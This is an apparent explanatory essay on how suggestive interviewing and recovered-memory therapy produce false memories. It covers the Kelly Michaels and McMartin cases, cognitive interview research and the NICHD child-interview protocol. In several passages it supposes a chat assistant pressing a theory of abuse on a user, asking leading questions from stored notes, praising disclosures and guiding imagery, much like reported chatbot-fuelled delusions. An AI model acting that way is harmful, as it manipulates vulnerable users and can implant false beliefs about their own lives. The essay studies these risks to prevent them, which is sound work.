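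In April 1988 a jury convicted Michaels on 115 counts, and the judge sentenced her to 47 years. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, overturned the convictions in *State v. Michaels* (1993). It ruled that the misuse of expert testimony about how abused children behave was enough to require reversal, but it also condemned the interviews. The state's Supreme Court then ruled that, before any retrial, prosecutors would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the children's statements were still reliable. Prosecutors dropped the case in December 1994, after Michaels had spent five years in prison. They told the judge that some witnesses were unavailable and some families refused to take part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sex Abuse Charges Dropped Against Day-Care Teacher*.

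No court established what happened at Wee Care. The state investigator taped nothing before 19 June 1985, and someone destroyed the original notes of some early interviews. The Committee of Concerned Social Scientists argued that without records of the first interviews, nobody could ever firmly conclude whether any abuse occurred.

### Testing the interviewers' techniques

The Wee Care investigators used so many techniques at once that we can't tell from the transcripts which ones distorted the children's accounts. Sena Garven and colleagues (1998) tested techniques from the McMartin Preschool case in California, which lasted seven years and ended without a conviction. A man visited a preschool and read the children a story. A week later, interviewers asked 66 children aged three to six about things he hadn't done. One group heard only suggestive questions and wrongly said yes to 17% of them.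 With the other group, the interviewers also said that other children had already told them about these things, praised the answers they wanted, showed disappointment at the rest and invited the children to speculate. This group wrongly said yes to 58% in interviews that took about five minutes.

*Allegations of wrongdoing* (2000), a follow-up with 120 children aged five to seven, tested praise and disapproval on their own. Children who received them made false allegations on 35% of the questions, compared with 12% for children who didn't. On outlandish questions, such as whether the visitor had taken them away in a helicopter, the figures were 52% and 5%. The children repeated their allegations in a second interview, in which nobody praised them.

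Interviewers' beliefs also affect the questions they ask. The Committee of Concerned Social Scientists describes an experiment by Pettit, Fegan and Howie (1990) in which a visitor to a preschool knocked a cake onto the floor. The researchers told the interviewers to avoid leading questions, but 30% of the interviewers' questions were leading. Interviewers who had received false information about the event asked four to five times as many misleading questions as the others. An AI assistant may likewise ask leading questions, despite its developer's instructions, if the conversation or a stored note about the user already contains a theory of what happened.

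These techniques were unusual even at the time. *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (2006) analysed 54 interviews and found that suggestive techniques were much more common in the two famous cases than in an ordinary child protection service's cases. Young children are also more suggestible than adults, so none of these percentages applies directly to an adult talking to an assistant.

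### Recovered-memory therapy

The adults who came to believe they had forgotten being abused usually did so with a therapist's help. Recovered-memory therapy was based on the idea that the mind blocks out childhood abuse, that the hidden memory causes problems such as depression or an eating disorder, and that the patient must recall the abuse to get better. Debra Poole and colleagues (1995) surveyed American and British psychologists and found that 71% had used some technique to help clients recover suspected memories of abuse. About a quarter had beliefs and practices that suggested they focused on recovering memories.

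Therapists often started from symptoms. One who saw insomnia or bulimia as a sign of forgotten abuse could treat the patient's lack of any such memory as further evidence of repression. This made the theory almost impossible to disprove, even though many people with these symptoms were never abused. The therapist then used guided imagery, in which the patient relaxed, pictured a childhood bedroom and described who came in. This closely resembles the exercises that produce imagination inflation.

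Police also used hypnosis, which had a reputation for unlocking memories. In a case the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided in 1981, a woman could not say who had attacked her until she was hypnotised and named her husband. The court required a hearing on whether the technique was reasonably reliable before she could testify to this. Jane Dywan and Kenneth Bowers (1983) asked people to recall 60 pictures every day for a week, then hypnotised some of them. The hypnotised people reported more new items, but most of these were wrong. Hypnosis seems to make people more willing to accept whatever comes to mind as a memory.

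In 1986 Nadean Cool, a nurse's aide in Wisconsin, went to a psychiatrist for help coping with something that had happened to her daughter. Through hypnosis and other techniques, she came to remember belonging to a satanic cult and watching the murder of a childhood friend, and to believe that she had more than 120 personalities. She later decided none of it was true and sued the psychiatrist. The case settled in 1997 for $2.4 million.

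Other patients sued their therapists and won, as Anderson et al. (2025) recount, and so did some accused relatives. In 1994 a California jury awarded Gary Ramona $500,000 after finding that his daughter's therapists had negligently encouraged false memories of abuse by him. His daughter never withdrew the accusation. Neither an award nor a retraction proves what happened in a childhood, since a patient may retract an accusation under pressure from her family, just as she may have made it under pressure from a therapist. But when a patient retracts a memory of satanic murders for which there was no body or missing child, the retraction is much more believable than the memory.

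The American Medical Association responded in 1994 by saying that recovered memories of childhood sexual abuse were of uncertain authenticity and needed outside verification. In 1997 the Royal College of Psychiatrists in Britain advised its members to avoid memory-recovery techniques that presuppose abuse the patient doesn't remember.

### Can people forget abuse?

*The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (2025) defines a repressed memory as a traumatic memory so painful that the mind stores it unconsciously, in pristine form but out of reach. Many clinicians now use the term dissociative amnesia instead, which emphasizes emotional barriers to retrieval. But Mangiulli et al. (2026) argue that the outcome is the same, and that therapists often treat dissociative amnesia with similar techniques, including hypnosis and guided imagery.

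There is good evidence that some people go years without recalling real abuse. Linda Williams (1994) traced 129 women whom a hospital had examined as girls after reports of sexual abuse. About 17 years later, 38% of them did not mention the recorded incident to an interviewer who asked detailed questions about their sexual history. Some had been too young at the time to form a lasting memory, and others may have remembered the incident but preferred not to say so. Gail Goodman and colleagues (2003) later studied 175 people whose cases had gone to prosecutors in childhood, and more than 80% reported the abuse.

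Elke Geraerts and colleagues (2007) looked for corroboration of people's memories of abuse, such as a confession or another victim of the same abuser. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered the abuse, 37% of those who had forgotten it and later recalled it outside therapy, and none of those who had recalled it during therapy. That last group was small, and an uncorroborated memory may still be true, but the pattern suggests that how a person recalled a memory matters more to its reliability than whether they had once forgotten it.

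Critics of the theory of repression accept that people forget abuse but see no need for a special mechanism to explain it. People generally remember traumatic events well, sometimes too well. When they don't, ordinary explanations may be enough. A young child, for example, may not have understood what was happening, or may have avoided thinking about it and later met few reminders. Some people also forget that they remembered. Jonathan Schooler described women who were shocked to recover a memory of abuse, but whose husbands said the women had talked about it years before.

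This account seems to fit the evidence better. It allows that a long-forgotten memory of abuse can be true, but gives no reason to think that an accurate copy is stored and can be retrieved with the right technique. An assistant therefore can't infer anything from a user's lack of childhood memories about whether anyone abused her.

Many clinicians say they believe that people repress traumatic memories. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs in unconscious repression and dissociative amnesia* (2025) cites a review of 21 surveys in which 61% of clinical psychologists believed in repression in the 1990s and 76% in surveys since 2010. By contrast, the Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists and Practitioners Don't See Eye to Eye on Repressed Memory* reports that mainstream therapists had become more sceptical over about twenty years. Roughly 60–80% of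 the clinicians and therapists surveyed still agreed to some extent that people often repress traumatic memories and can retrieve them in therapy, compared with fewer than 30% of research psychologists. Chris Brewin objects that such questions don't measure belief in unconscious repression, because someone thinking only of ordinary forgetting or avoidance could also agree.

For *Beliefs About Children's Memory and Child Investigative Interviewing Practices*, Erens, Otgaar and colleagues (2020) surveyed 158 Dutch child-protection workers. About 95% knew that suggestion can influence memories, yet 74% thought that certain therapies can accurately retrieve repressed ones. A language model learns from text by people who hold both beliefs, so it may well reproduce both.

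### Silence and disbelief

The Wee Care investigators had some reason to persist. Abused children often keep silent out of shame or fear of the consequences, as Erens and colleagues note. Kamala London and colleagues (2005) reviewed surveys of adults who reported sexual abuse in childhood and found that only about a third had told anyone at the time.

Open questions alone can miss real events. The Committee of Concerned Social Scientists describes a 1991 study in which girls aged five and seven had a medical check-up, which for half of them included a genital examination. When asked openly what had happened, 78% of the girls who had this examination didn't mention it. When the interviewer pointed to a doll and asked directly whether the doctor had touched them there, only 22% of their answers were wrong denials. But 9% of the girls who had not had the examination also said yes. In another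 study, half of the three-year-olds whom the doctor had not touched there said yes to the same kind of question. Whether a direct question is worth asking therefore depends heavily on who is being asked.

Many victims who do speak up are not believed. John Henry Wigmore, in his classic American treatise on evidence, recommended that psychiatrists examine women who brought sexual complaints. In 2014 a former patient reported that Larry Nassar, a sports doctor at Michigan State University, had abused her during an appointment. University investigators accepted that what he did was medical treatment, and he kept seeing patients for two more years. He later pleaded guilty to sexual assault, and well over a hundred women and girls described his abuse in court.

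An interviewer can also talk a witness out of an accurate account. In a 1989 experiment that the Committee describes, children watched a man either clean dolls or play roughly with them. Some interviewers then suggested that he had only been cleaning, and others that he had misbehaved. When the interviewer's version contradicted what the children had seen, most of them adopted it, and 90% of their answers about what the man did agreed with the interviewer. If a man writes that his uncle abused him and an assistant replies that such memories are often false, it is pressing an interpretation on him with no more knowledge of the event than a therapist who insists on abuse.

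Courts face the same two risks. Critics of the *Michaels* ruling argued that it created a new barrier for child witnesses. But the ruling doesn't automatically exclude their evidence. In a New Jersey case decided on appeal in 2023, the trial judge had found that a detective used none of the improper practices identified in *Michaels*, and had admitted the child's statement.

### The same pattern in a chat

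The nursery interviews and the therapy share four features, each of which could appear in a conversation with an assistant. The last column gives invented examples.

| Feature | Wee Care interviews | Recovered-memory therapy | Possible form in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helper with a prior hypothesis | An investigator treats interviews as the start of healing | A therapist reads bulimia as a sign of abuse | "Gaps like yours often point to trauma." |
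| Repetition | Investigators repeat questions after a child says no | The search continues over months of sessions | A stored note brings the theory into every new chat |
| Praise for disclosure | "I am so proud of you" | The therapist welcomes each new memory as progress | "That's a real breakthrough." |
| Imagining as a route to recall | "How do you think Kelly used this fork?" | The patient pictures who enters the bedroom | "Picture the hallway. Who is standing there?" |

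A user may arrive convinced that something happened to her, so the hypothesis need not come from the assistant. An assistant that agrees with her every night for three months would supply the other three features, much as in some reported cases of delusions that grew during long conversations with chatbots. The assistant also has no colleague or supervisor who might ask whether there is another explanation.

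Court records can't show how often this would happen. Cases reach court because something has gone badly wrong, and nobody knows how many patients went through hypnosis or guided imagery without acquiring a false memory, or acquired one and never sued. Chat logs could give a better count because they usually record a conversation from its first message, while the Wee Care tapes start weeks after the first questions.

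## The cognitive interview and the experiments on it

In 1984, the American psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher published the first test of the cognitive interview, a method for helping witnesses remember more without giving them information about the event. A 1975 RAND Corporation study had found that solving a case depended heavily on eyewitness testimony, but ordinary police interviews often left that testimony incomplete. Some police forces used hypnosis to get more, and several American states responded by restricting what a hypnotised witness could say in court. Geiselman and Fisher wanted a method that avoided these restrictions and relied on two principles that memory researchers already accepted.

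### Two principles of memory

The first principle, encoding specificity, is that a cue helps people recall an event to the extent that it overlaps with what they encoded at the time. Suppose the woman with the scarf noticed a loud radio as she took off her coat in her friend's hall. Thinking of the radio may help her remember the hall, but thinking of the weather may not. Someone else at the dinner might need a different cue, and an interviewer who wasn't there can only guess which cues will work.

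The second principle is that a memory has many elements, so a person can reach it by several routes. The woman may not recall the scarf when she thinks about her clothes, but may recall it when she thinks about stepping out into the cold. So one failed attempt doesn't prove that the memory is gone, and trying another route is worthwhile. The Wee Care investigators also tried again after a child said no, but they repeated the accusation until the answer changed.

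### The four original techniques

The original method turns these principles into four instructions. The wording in the table adapts them to the Saturday dinner.

| Technique | What an interviewer might say |
|---|---|
| Reinstating the context | "Think back to your friend's house. Picture the kitchen, and think about how you were feeling." |
| Reporting everything | "Tell me everything you can, even things that seem trivial or that you only partly remember." |
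| Changing the order | "Start with leaving at eleven. What happened just before that?" |
| Changing perspective | "What do you think your friend saw while you were talking in the kitchen?" |

*Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* gives the core instruction for context reinstatement as "reinstate in your mind the context surrounding the event". The interviewer then asks the witness to consider the layout of the scene, the weather, nearby people and objects, and their own thoughts and feelings. In *Drawing to Remember*, interviewers spoke slowly and paused for ten seconds after each instruction. A good prompt names a kind of context without supplying details, so "think about the lighting" is better than "picture the dim kitchen".

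Asking witnesses to report everything helps because they otherwise leave out what they think is unimportant, and because one partial detail can lead to another. Interviewers often add an instruction not to guess, which in *Drawing to Remember* is "I only want you to tell me what you actually remember, please don't guess". The witness should include details that seem unimportant but leave out anything she doesn't remember, and in doing the first she can easily stop doing the second.

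Someone who recounts an event from the beginning can rely on her knowledge of what usually happens next. Starting from the end makes this harder, so it may bring out details that don't fit the usual pattern.

Many practitioners drop the fourth technique, changing perspective, because witnesses may take it as an invitation to speculate. The woman doesn't know what her friend saw, so she can answer only by inferring it, and she may later remember the inference as something she saw herself.

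An early experiment by Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues tested each technique separately and found all four useful. Horry, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview*, describe the first two, context reinstatement and reporting everything, as the most effective and the ones interviewers use most.

### The enhanced version

These techniques don't help much if the interviewer keeps interrupting the witness, so in 1987 Fisher, Geiselman and colleagues added advice on how to run the conversation. They reported that the enhanced version produced 45% more correct information than the original.

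The interviewer begins by building rapport, explaining what will happen and showing interest in the person. She then gives the witness control by telling him to take as much time as he needs and to start, pause and stop when he likes. She doesn't interrupt while he talks, and she waits after he stops before asking anything. A chat assistant can take back control by answering a short first message with four questions, even though it can't interrupt someone mid-sentence.

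The interviewer also fits her questions to what the witness has already said. In an experiment by Dando, Dando and colleagues (2026), reported in *Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode*, interviewers noted each topic as the witness raised it, then went through the topics in the same order. They used cued invitations, such as "earlier you mentioned you saw a woman" followed by a request to tell them everything about her. They asked only about topics the witness had raised, so an interviewer following this procedure would never have mentioned a taxi. They also thanked participants for explaining what they remembered, which rewards the effort of remembering without confirming any particular answer.

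### The first trials

In the 1984 test, sixteen psychology students, who thought they had volunteered for an experiment on improving their memory, witnessed a staged incident, and the new techniques improved their recall of it. *Memory Enhancement Techniques for Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime* (1986), which Geiselman, Fisher and two colleagues wrote for the US Department of Justice, describes four larger experiments. In the first, people watched films of simulated violent crimes. Two days later, experienced police personnel interviewed them individually, using the cognitive interview, hypnosis or a standard police interview. The cognitive interview and hypnosis both produced significantly more correct information than the standard interview, and the three methods did not differ in the amount of incorrect or confabulated information.

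Hypnosis did better here than in the picture-recall experiment by Dywan and Bowers, where most of the new items were wrong. One possible reason is that a hypnotist also asks the witness to mentally return to the scene, a form of context reinstatement. Police could now get a similar gain without hypnosis.

The second experiment repeated the result with people who were not students and had less education, and the third tested the techniques separately. In the fourth, the cognitive interview made witnesses less likely to adopt a false detail from a misleading question. Across the early studies, the gain in correct recall over a standard interview ranged from 17% to 63%.

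### More correct details and a few more errors

*The cognitive interview* (1999), a meta-analysis by Günter Köhnken and colleagues, covers 55 comparisons involving nearly 2,500 interviewees. The method increased the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect by psychologists' standards, and the number of incorrect details by 0.28, a small one. Accuracy was 85% with the cognitive interview and 82% with standard interviews. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Amina Memon, Christian Meissner and Joanne Fraser found effects of 1.20 for correct details and 0.24 for errors, with no reliable difference in confabulations, which are invented details. The additional errors therefore seem to be mostly distortions of details that were present in the event.

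Accuracy is the proportion of reported details that are correct, so it can stay the same or rise even when the number of errors increases. Suppose a witness would give 41 correct details and 9 wrong ones in a standard interview (82% accuracy), but 68 correct and 12 wrong in a cognitive interview (85%). The cognitive interview adds three errors, but accuracy rises because 27 of the 30 additional details are correct. Accuracy would stay the same if the additional details were as reliable as the rest, and would fall only if they were less reliable.

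Horry and colleagues give one explanation for why errors increase. People report something only when they are sure enough of it, and encouragement to report everything lowers that threshold. They then add details they are less sure of, which are more often wrong. People also choose how precise to be. "A light-coloured car" is more likely to be right than "a light silver car", but a witness trying hard to give detail may say "silver". An assistant that asks for more detail should therefore get more errors too, and it would help if it kept the user's "I think" attached to whatever she was unsure of.

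Köhnken and colleagues found larger gains for staged events than for films, and when the interviewees had taken part in the event. Both results are encouraging for people trying to remember their own lives. However, the enhanced version's extra detail came with more errors than the original version produced.

### Whose cues

The first principle implies that cues chosen by the witness should work better than cues chosen by an interviewer. Dando and colleagues tested this with 149 adults who watched a 56-second film of a shop robbery and were interviewed two days later. One group heard the standard context-reinstatement instructions. Another drew whatever reminded them of what had happened. The third repeatedly thought back to the film and said the first word that came to mind. Everyone then gave a free account and answered the same kind of follow-up questions.

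| How the witness returned to the event | Correct details | Errors | Confabulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 25.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Saying the first words that came to mind | 22.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Following the interviewer's instructions | 20.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The gain in correct details is substantial, but the differences in errors and confabulations are only about one detail per person. The experiment suggests that an assistant could elicit at least as much detail as the standard instructions do by asking for the first few words that come to mind, a prompt that doesn't suggest any details itself. It doesn't show that the standard instructions are useless, because every group received some help.

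Participants who followed the interviewer's instructions found the technique harder to carry out and had more difficulty remembering. Building and holding a mental picture takes effort that could otherwise go into recalling. It can also bring back intrusive images for traumatised people, and it works poorly for people with little or no mental imagery. Yet all three groups of participants rated their technique about equally useful and were about equally confident in their memories. Asking users whether a technique helped them would therefore have missed a 26% difference in how much they correctly recalled.

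### A written interview with no interviewer

In 2009 Fiona Gabbert and colleagues introduced the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that witnesses complete without an interviewer when there are too many of them for police to interview promptly. According to *The effect of response modality on witness statements* (Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), the first part explains context reinstatement and reporting everything, tells witnesses not to guess, and asks for a full account. Later parts ask for a description of the perpetrator, a sketch of the scene, and details of other possible witnesses, any vehicles that may have been involved, and anything the witness has not yet mentioned. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, recommends the booklet for incidents with many witnesses.

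Before chatbots, this booklet was the closest thing to a text assistant that psychologists had tested, since a person sits alone, reads instructions and writes down what she remembers. But a chatbot can also praise an answer, turn a stray remark into a leading question, or notice that someone has misunderstood. The booklet can't do any of these because it gives everyone the same text.

Horry and colleagues combined 19 studies of the booklet. People who used it immediately after an event reported about 23 more correct details and 3 more incorrect ones than people who wrote down what they remembered without it, and their accuracy was about two percentage points lower. Roughly 87% of the additional details were right. In standard deviations, the overall effects were 0.99 for correct details, 0.75 for incorrect ones and −0.23 for accuracy. In the three comparisons where the other group also received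 a structured series of prompts, the gain in correct details was small and unreliable, so much of the benefit may come from going through the event in stages.

The booklet increases errors more than the cognitive interview does. Horry and colleagues suggest that witnesses may skim a written instruction not to guess, whereas an interviewer can stress the instruction, check that the witness has understood it and repeat it. The comparison is rough, because most people in the booklet's control groups wrote freely, while those in the cognitive interview's control groups had an interviewer. Still, users may also skim an assistant's written warnings, though an assistant, unlike the booklet, can repeat the warning when a user writes "maybe".

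The booklet's main purpose is to preserve memories until a later interview, and the results for this are better. In the later interview, witnesses who had used the booklet gave more correct details, by 0.56 standard deviations, and were more accurate, by 0.36. In ten of the 19 comparisons for correct details, the other group had not recalled the event early, so some of the gain may come from early recall itself rather than from the booklet. Two of the review's five authors helped to create the booklet. Its creators' studies did not show reliably larger benefits than other studies, but there are too few studies for this to be a strong check.

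Gomes and colleagues tested a digital version, which is closer still to a chat window. They showed 93 students a three-minute film of two men hiding and moving a body. Half an hour later, a third of them typed their answers, a third spoke them, and a third did nothing. Speaking took 18 minutes and typing took 30, but the accounts were about equally detailed and about 90% accurate. A week later, the students who had spoken recalled 70 correct details, those who had typed recalled 67, and the rest recalled 51. The students who had given a first account repeated 67% of its correct details, but also 55% of its incorrect ones. If an assistant's question puts an error into a user's first account, she may well repeat it a week later.

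Between the two accounts, the students read a news report with eight false details, such as the men meeting at a coffee shop instead of a school. Having used the digital form did not reliably protect them from repeating these details. But even the students who had given no early account repeated fewer than one of the eight on average, so there was little room for improvement. Other researchers disagree about whether the booklet protects people from misinformation. False details also seem harder to resist when they come from another person in conversation than from a news report. An assistant can't count on a careful first account to protect a user from an error in the assistant's later summary.

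### Where the evidence runs out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from cooperative adults who watched a short film or a staged event and expected to be asked about it. Losing a scarf is different, because people usually put things down while thinking about something else. One experiment in the review by Horry and colleagues comes close to this, because Krix and colleagues (2014) divided some witnesses' attention while they watched an event. Among these witnesses, those who used the booklet reported about 10 more correct details and 6 more incorrect ones than those who wrote freely, so more than a third of the extra details were wrong. Among witnesses who had paid full attention, those who used the booklet reported 35 more correct details and again 6 more incorrect ones. Each group had only 22 people, but the result makes sense, because encouragement can't help people recall something they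 never noticed.

The method may also work poorly for some people. In a small study by Maras and colleagues (2014), some autistic adults used the booklet and others answered similarly structured prompts without its memory instructions. The booklet group reported no more correct details than the other group and about twice as many incorrect ones.

A larger gap in the research is how well these methods work after long delays. The review by Horry and colleagues included only studies in which people used the booklet within an hour of the event, and other work suggests that it helps less after a day or more. As memories fade, people rely more on what such events are usually like, so a witness to a bank robbery may report a gun that nobody had. Few experiments have tested the cognitive interview on events decades old, and researchers seldom have a record of such events to check memories against.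 The interview's success with a film people watched two days earlier is little evidence of how well it would work on memories of being six.

### When there may be no memory

Context reinstatement resembles the guided imagery of recovered-memory therapy, since in both a person pictures a room and describes what is in it. But the woman with the scarf remembers going to the dinner, so when she pictures the kitchen, she is picturing part of an event she experienced. Therapy patients who pictured someone coming into their bedroom often had no memory of that happening.

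A person may not be able to tell which of these she is doing from the feeling of remembering. *Journeying to the past* suggests that context reinstatement may generally produce a strong sense of reliving an event. It notes that researchers have measured how much people recall with the technique but have paid little attention to how the experience feels. If context reinstatement does have this effect, the vividness of a scene recalled after such an exercise is weak evidence that the scene is true.

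Returning to the right setting can also distort memory. In the experiments in *The Dark Side of Context*, people saw pictures of objects against background scenes. When the original scene was shown again during the test, they recognised more of the objects they had seen, but they also more often mistook similar objects for ones they had seen. The woman might picture her friend's hall and correctly remember a scarf hanging there, but mistake someone else's scarf for her own.

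Sharman and Powell (2012) tested the danger directly in *Do Cognitive Interview Instructions Contribute to False Beliefs and Memories?* Participants rated how confident they were that various childhood events had happened to them. Two weeks later, they received either context reinstatement or the instruction to report everything for one false event, both instructions for a second, and neither for a third. The instructions had little or no effect on false beliefs or false memories. This is reassuring, but participants received the instructions in a single session. When Murphy and colleagues repeated the shopping-mall study, false reports became more common with each interview.

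Asking someone to picture a scene therefore seems unlikely to create a memory by itself. The risk is greater when someone also claims that the event took place, as in the implantation studies that combined personal details with an imagination exercise. An assistant can reasonably ask a user to picture the hall if she has said she remembers the dinner. If she says she remembers nothing of one summer but suspects something happened, she has no remembered event to return to, so whatever she pictures will have to come from another source.

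## The NICHD protocol and the field studies of it

The cognitive interview suits a witness who has an event to recall, but in a child abuse investigation the interviewer often doesn't know whether abuse occurred. Researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) published a script for interviewing children in these investigations in 2000, after the daycare cases had shown how badly such interviews could go. The script gives the child every chance to raise the subject and describe it before the interviewer adds anything.

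Experts already agreed on most of the advice behind the NICHD protocol. But in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness*, Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007) cite studies from six countries in which interviewers rarely followed that advice, often while believing they did. The NICHD researchers therefore turned the advice into wording that interviewers could read aloud.

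### The phases in order

ISPCAN's *Revised Investigative Interview* (2021), a recent version of the script from an international child-protection society, provides wording for every phase. The interviewer gives her name, points out the camera and explains that "my job is to talk to children about things that have happened to them". This tells the child the purpose of the conversation without revealing what anyone suspects.

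In the original order, the ground rules come next. Children are used to teachers who already know the answers to their own questions, so they may guess rather than look ignorant, and may not dare to contradict an adult. The interviewer therefore has the child practise. She asks a boy, for example, what she had for breakfast. If he guesses, she points out that he wasn't there and tells him to say "I don't know". Then she tells him he is a two-year-old girl and waits for him to correct her. Lyon's *Ten Step Investigative Interview* (2005), an adaptation of the protocol, follows "What is my dog's name?" with "Do you have a dog?", so that children learn to say "I don't know" only when it is true.

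To build rapport, the interviewer asks an open question such as "Tell me about the things you like to do." This puts the child at ease and gets him used to doing most of the talking.

The practice narrative comes next. The interviewer picks a recent pleasant event unrelated to the suspicion, such as a birthday party, and asks the child to describe it "from beginning to end, as best you can". She follows up with the same open prompts she will use later, which shows the child how much detail she wants.

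In *The NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013) tested this preparation by interviewing 128 children aged five to seven about an event staged four to six weeks earlier. Children responded most fully if they had practised describing a past event in answer to open prompts. The researchers also asked about an event that had never happened. When they asked about it first, children who had practised with directive and yes/no questions were the least accurate, perhaps because such practice teaches a child that every question has an answer.

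Brown and colleagues cite field studies in which children said less about the suspected abuse after a longer rapport phase. The long warm-up may have tired the children, but interviewers may also have spent longer with children who were quiet from the start.

The interviewer turns to the investigation only after this, saying "I want to talk about why you are here today." If the child says nothing relevant, she asks why he thinks his mother brought him. Later prompts become more specific, from "has anybody been bothering you?" to a short summary of the suspicion that doesn't name the suspect. She stops these prompts as soon as the child makes an allegation, and she can end the interview if he makes none. This is the riskiest phase, because the last prompts tell the child what adults suspect.

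Broad prompts can also fail. In *Improving Interviews with Children in Abuse Cases* (Morlat and Alison, 2026), an American interviewer says that some of the hardest interviews involve a teenage girl who thinks she is in a romance with an adult man. If the interviewer asks whether anything happened that wasn't right, the girl honestly says no.

Once a child has made an allegation, the interviewer asks him to tell her everything that happened and prompts him to continue with "And then what happened?" She finds out whether it happened once or more than once, and takes one incident at a time. She then asks what happened between two moments the child has mentioned, or uses cued invitations such as "Tell me more about the touching." According to Lamb and colleagues' review, cues that name an action, as this one does, work better at every age than cues that name a person or an object. Questions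 about a stretch of time only start to help at about age eight.

When open prompts bring nothing more, the interviewer asks directive questions. She then takes a break, writes down any option-posing questions she still wants to ask, and considers whether an open prompt would do instead. If she asks one, such as "were other people there with you?", she follows a yes with "Tell me everything about that." A child can say yes without remembering anyone, but will find it harder to describe a person he doesn't remember. Because the option-posing questions come after the free account, nothing they suggest can affect it.

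Near the end, the interviewer asks who else knows and how they found out, which can reveal earlier conversations that may have shaped the account. She closes with a few minutes on a neutral topic, starting with what the child will do afterwards, so that he doesn't leave right after talking about abuse.

### What changed in real interviews

*The NICHD Protocol* (2015), a review by experts from several countries, lists nine countries where the protocol has directly influenced interviewing practice. Lamb and colleagues' 2007 review covers field studies in the United States, Britain, Israel and Canada. In these studies, interviewers using the protocol asked at least three times as many open questions as they did without it, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. About half of the relevant details came from free recall, as did more than 80% of preschoolers' first disclosures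 of sexual abuse. Many practitioners had doubted that open questions would work with children that young.

Even with the protocol, option-posing and suggestive questions still produced about a quarter of the details. Researchers also did not randomly assign children to the two kinds of interview. In Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues' British study (2009), for example, police interviewed 50 alleged victims with the protocol, and the researchers compared them with 50 similar children interviewed without it. Interviewers who adopted the protocol usually received training and feedback as well, so the script alone may not explain the improvement.

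The protocol also seems to affect what happens to a case. Pipe, Orbach and colleagues (2008), in *Do Best Practice Interviews with Child Abuse Victims Influence Case Processing?*, followed 1,280 cases that the same group of American detectives handled before and after their training. Prosecutors filed charges in 45.0% of the earlier cases and 54.4% of the later ones. Of the few cases that went to trial, 7 of 13 ended in a conviction before the training and 16 of 17 after. These figures suggest that the statements became more useful to prosecutors, but they don't show that the statements became more accurate, since a detailed false account could also lead to a charge.

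### Checking what children said

Field researchers seldom know what happened. *Online Simulation Training of Child Sexual Abuse Interviews With Feedback* reports that only 10–35% of alleged sexual abuse cases have physical evidence. Even then, the evidence can't confirm most of what a child says about who said what and in which room.

Researchers have therefore looked for indirect checks. Two 2001 studies described by Brown and colleagues found that children contradicted themselves more often in answers to option-posing and suggestive questions than in answers to invitations. But consistency is only a rough guide to truth, because a child can repeat the same mistake.

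A 2007 study by Lamb's group compared children's statements with what the suspects said. Suspects were more likely to confirm details children gave in response to invitations than details from option-posing or suggestive questions. This is better evidence, since a suspect has little reason to confirm a false incriminating detail. However, relatively few of the details came up in both the child's and the suspect's accounts. Children may also mention the central facts first when asked openly, and central facts are easier for a suspect to confirm, however the question is worded.

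Staged events avoid these problems. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, invitations drew more detail than directive questions with no loss of accuracy. The children were highly accurate overall. Their mistakes were mostly about peripheral details and came more often in answers to directive and yes/no questions. *Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval* reports a similar advantage for recall prompts among 59 children, 27 of them autistic, whose accounts the researchers checked against a video. Nobody had abused, threatened or silenced these children, so the experiments can't show how accurate a frightened child is. But the field studies and the experiments have different weaknesses, and in both, open questions brought more reliable answers.

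### Support that doesn't depend on the answer

According to Lamb and colleagues' review, more than a third of suspected victims reported no abuse in formal interviews, though some of them had certainly suffered it. The original protocol did little to help these children. Interviewers often became less supportive when a child was uncooperative, which made the child even more reluctant.

In response, the NICHD researchers developed the Revised Protocol. According to *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases*, it moves rapport-building ahead of the ground rules, continues supportive comments throughout the interview, and allows several sessions if necessary. The support is meant to be non-contingent, meaning the child receives it whatever he says. The interviewer can use the child's name, ask how he is feeling, acknowledge that he is embarrassed, or tell him that it is his choice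 whether to talk and that "I will accept what you decide".

The Wee Care investigators were also warm, but only when children cooperated, and the McMartin experiments showed that praising or disapproving of particular answers increases false allegations. A child who is treated just as kindly for saying "nothing happened" as for making an accusation has no such reason to change his answer. An assistant could likewise thank a user for going back over a painful evening whether or not she remembered anything. If it says "that's a really useful detail" only when she produces something new, she learns to produce more new details.

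In practice, the distinction is hard to maintain. The ISPCAN script has the interviewer tell children that they have given lots of information and that this really helps, but only if they have made an allegation. Some other statements in the script, such as "people are worried about you", assume quite a lot. The script reserves that one for reluctant children in cases with independent evidence, but Tamm, Otzipka and Volbert (2021), in *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol*, point out that the protocol doesn't specify what that evidence must be.

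Tamm and colleagues asked 187 adults to imagine that police had contacted them about a former teacher suspected of abusing pupils. Half were asked to imagine that he had abused them and that they had never told anyone, and the other half that he had not abused them. Participants then rated how each of the protocol's supportive statements would affect their well-being, their willingness to talk and the pressure they felt. They found most statements supportive, but some felt like pressure to say what the interviewer expected. There were few differences between the two groups. The study didn't test whether people would give in to this pressure in a real interview, but the result is a reason to test each statement separately.

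Several field studies have found that more children disclose abuse with the Revised Protocol than with the original. In one, suspected victims of abuse within the family were less reluctant when interviewed with the Revised Protocol, and the less reluctant children gave more relevant details. Tamm and colleagues note that these studies covered only cases in which other evidence supported the allegation. No field study that they knew of included children who had not been abused, so nobody has measured whether the added support also produces false allegations. A meta-analysis they cite found that non-contingent support made children's statements more accurate, though much of that support was non-verbal. In the experiment with autistic and other children, support helped two weeks after the event but not two months after it.

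### Knowing the rules and following them

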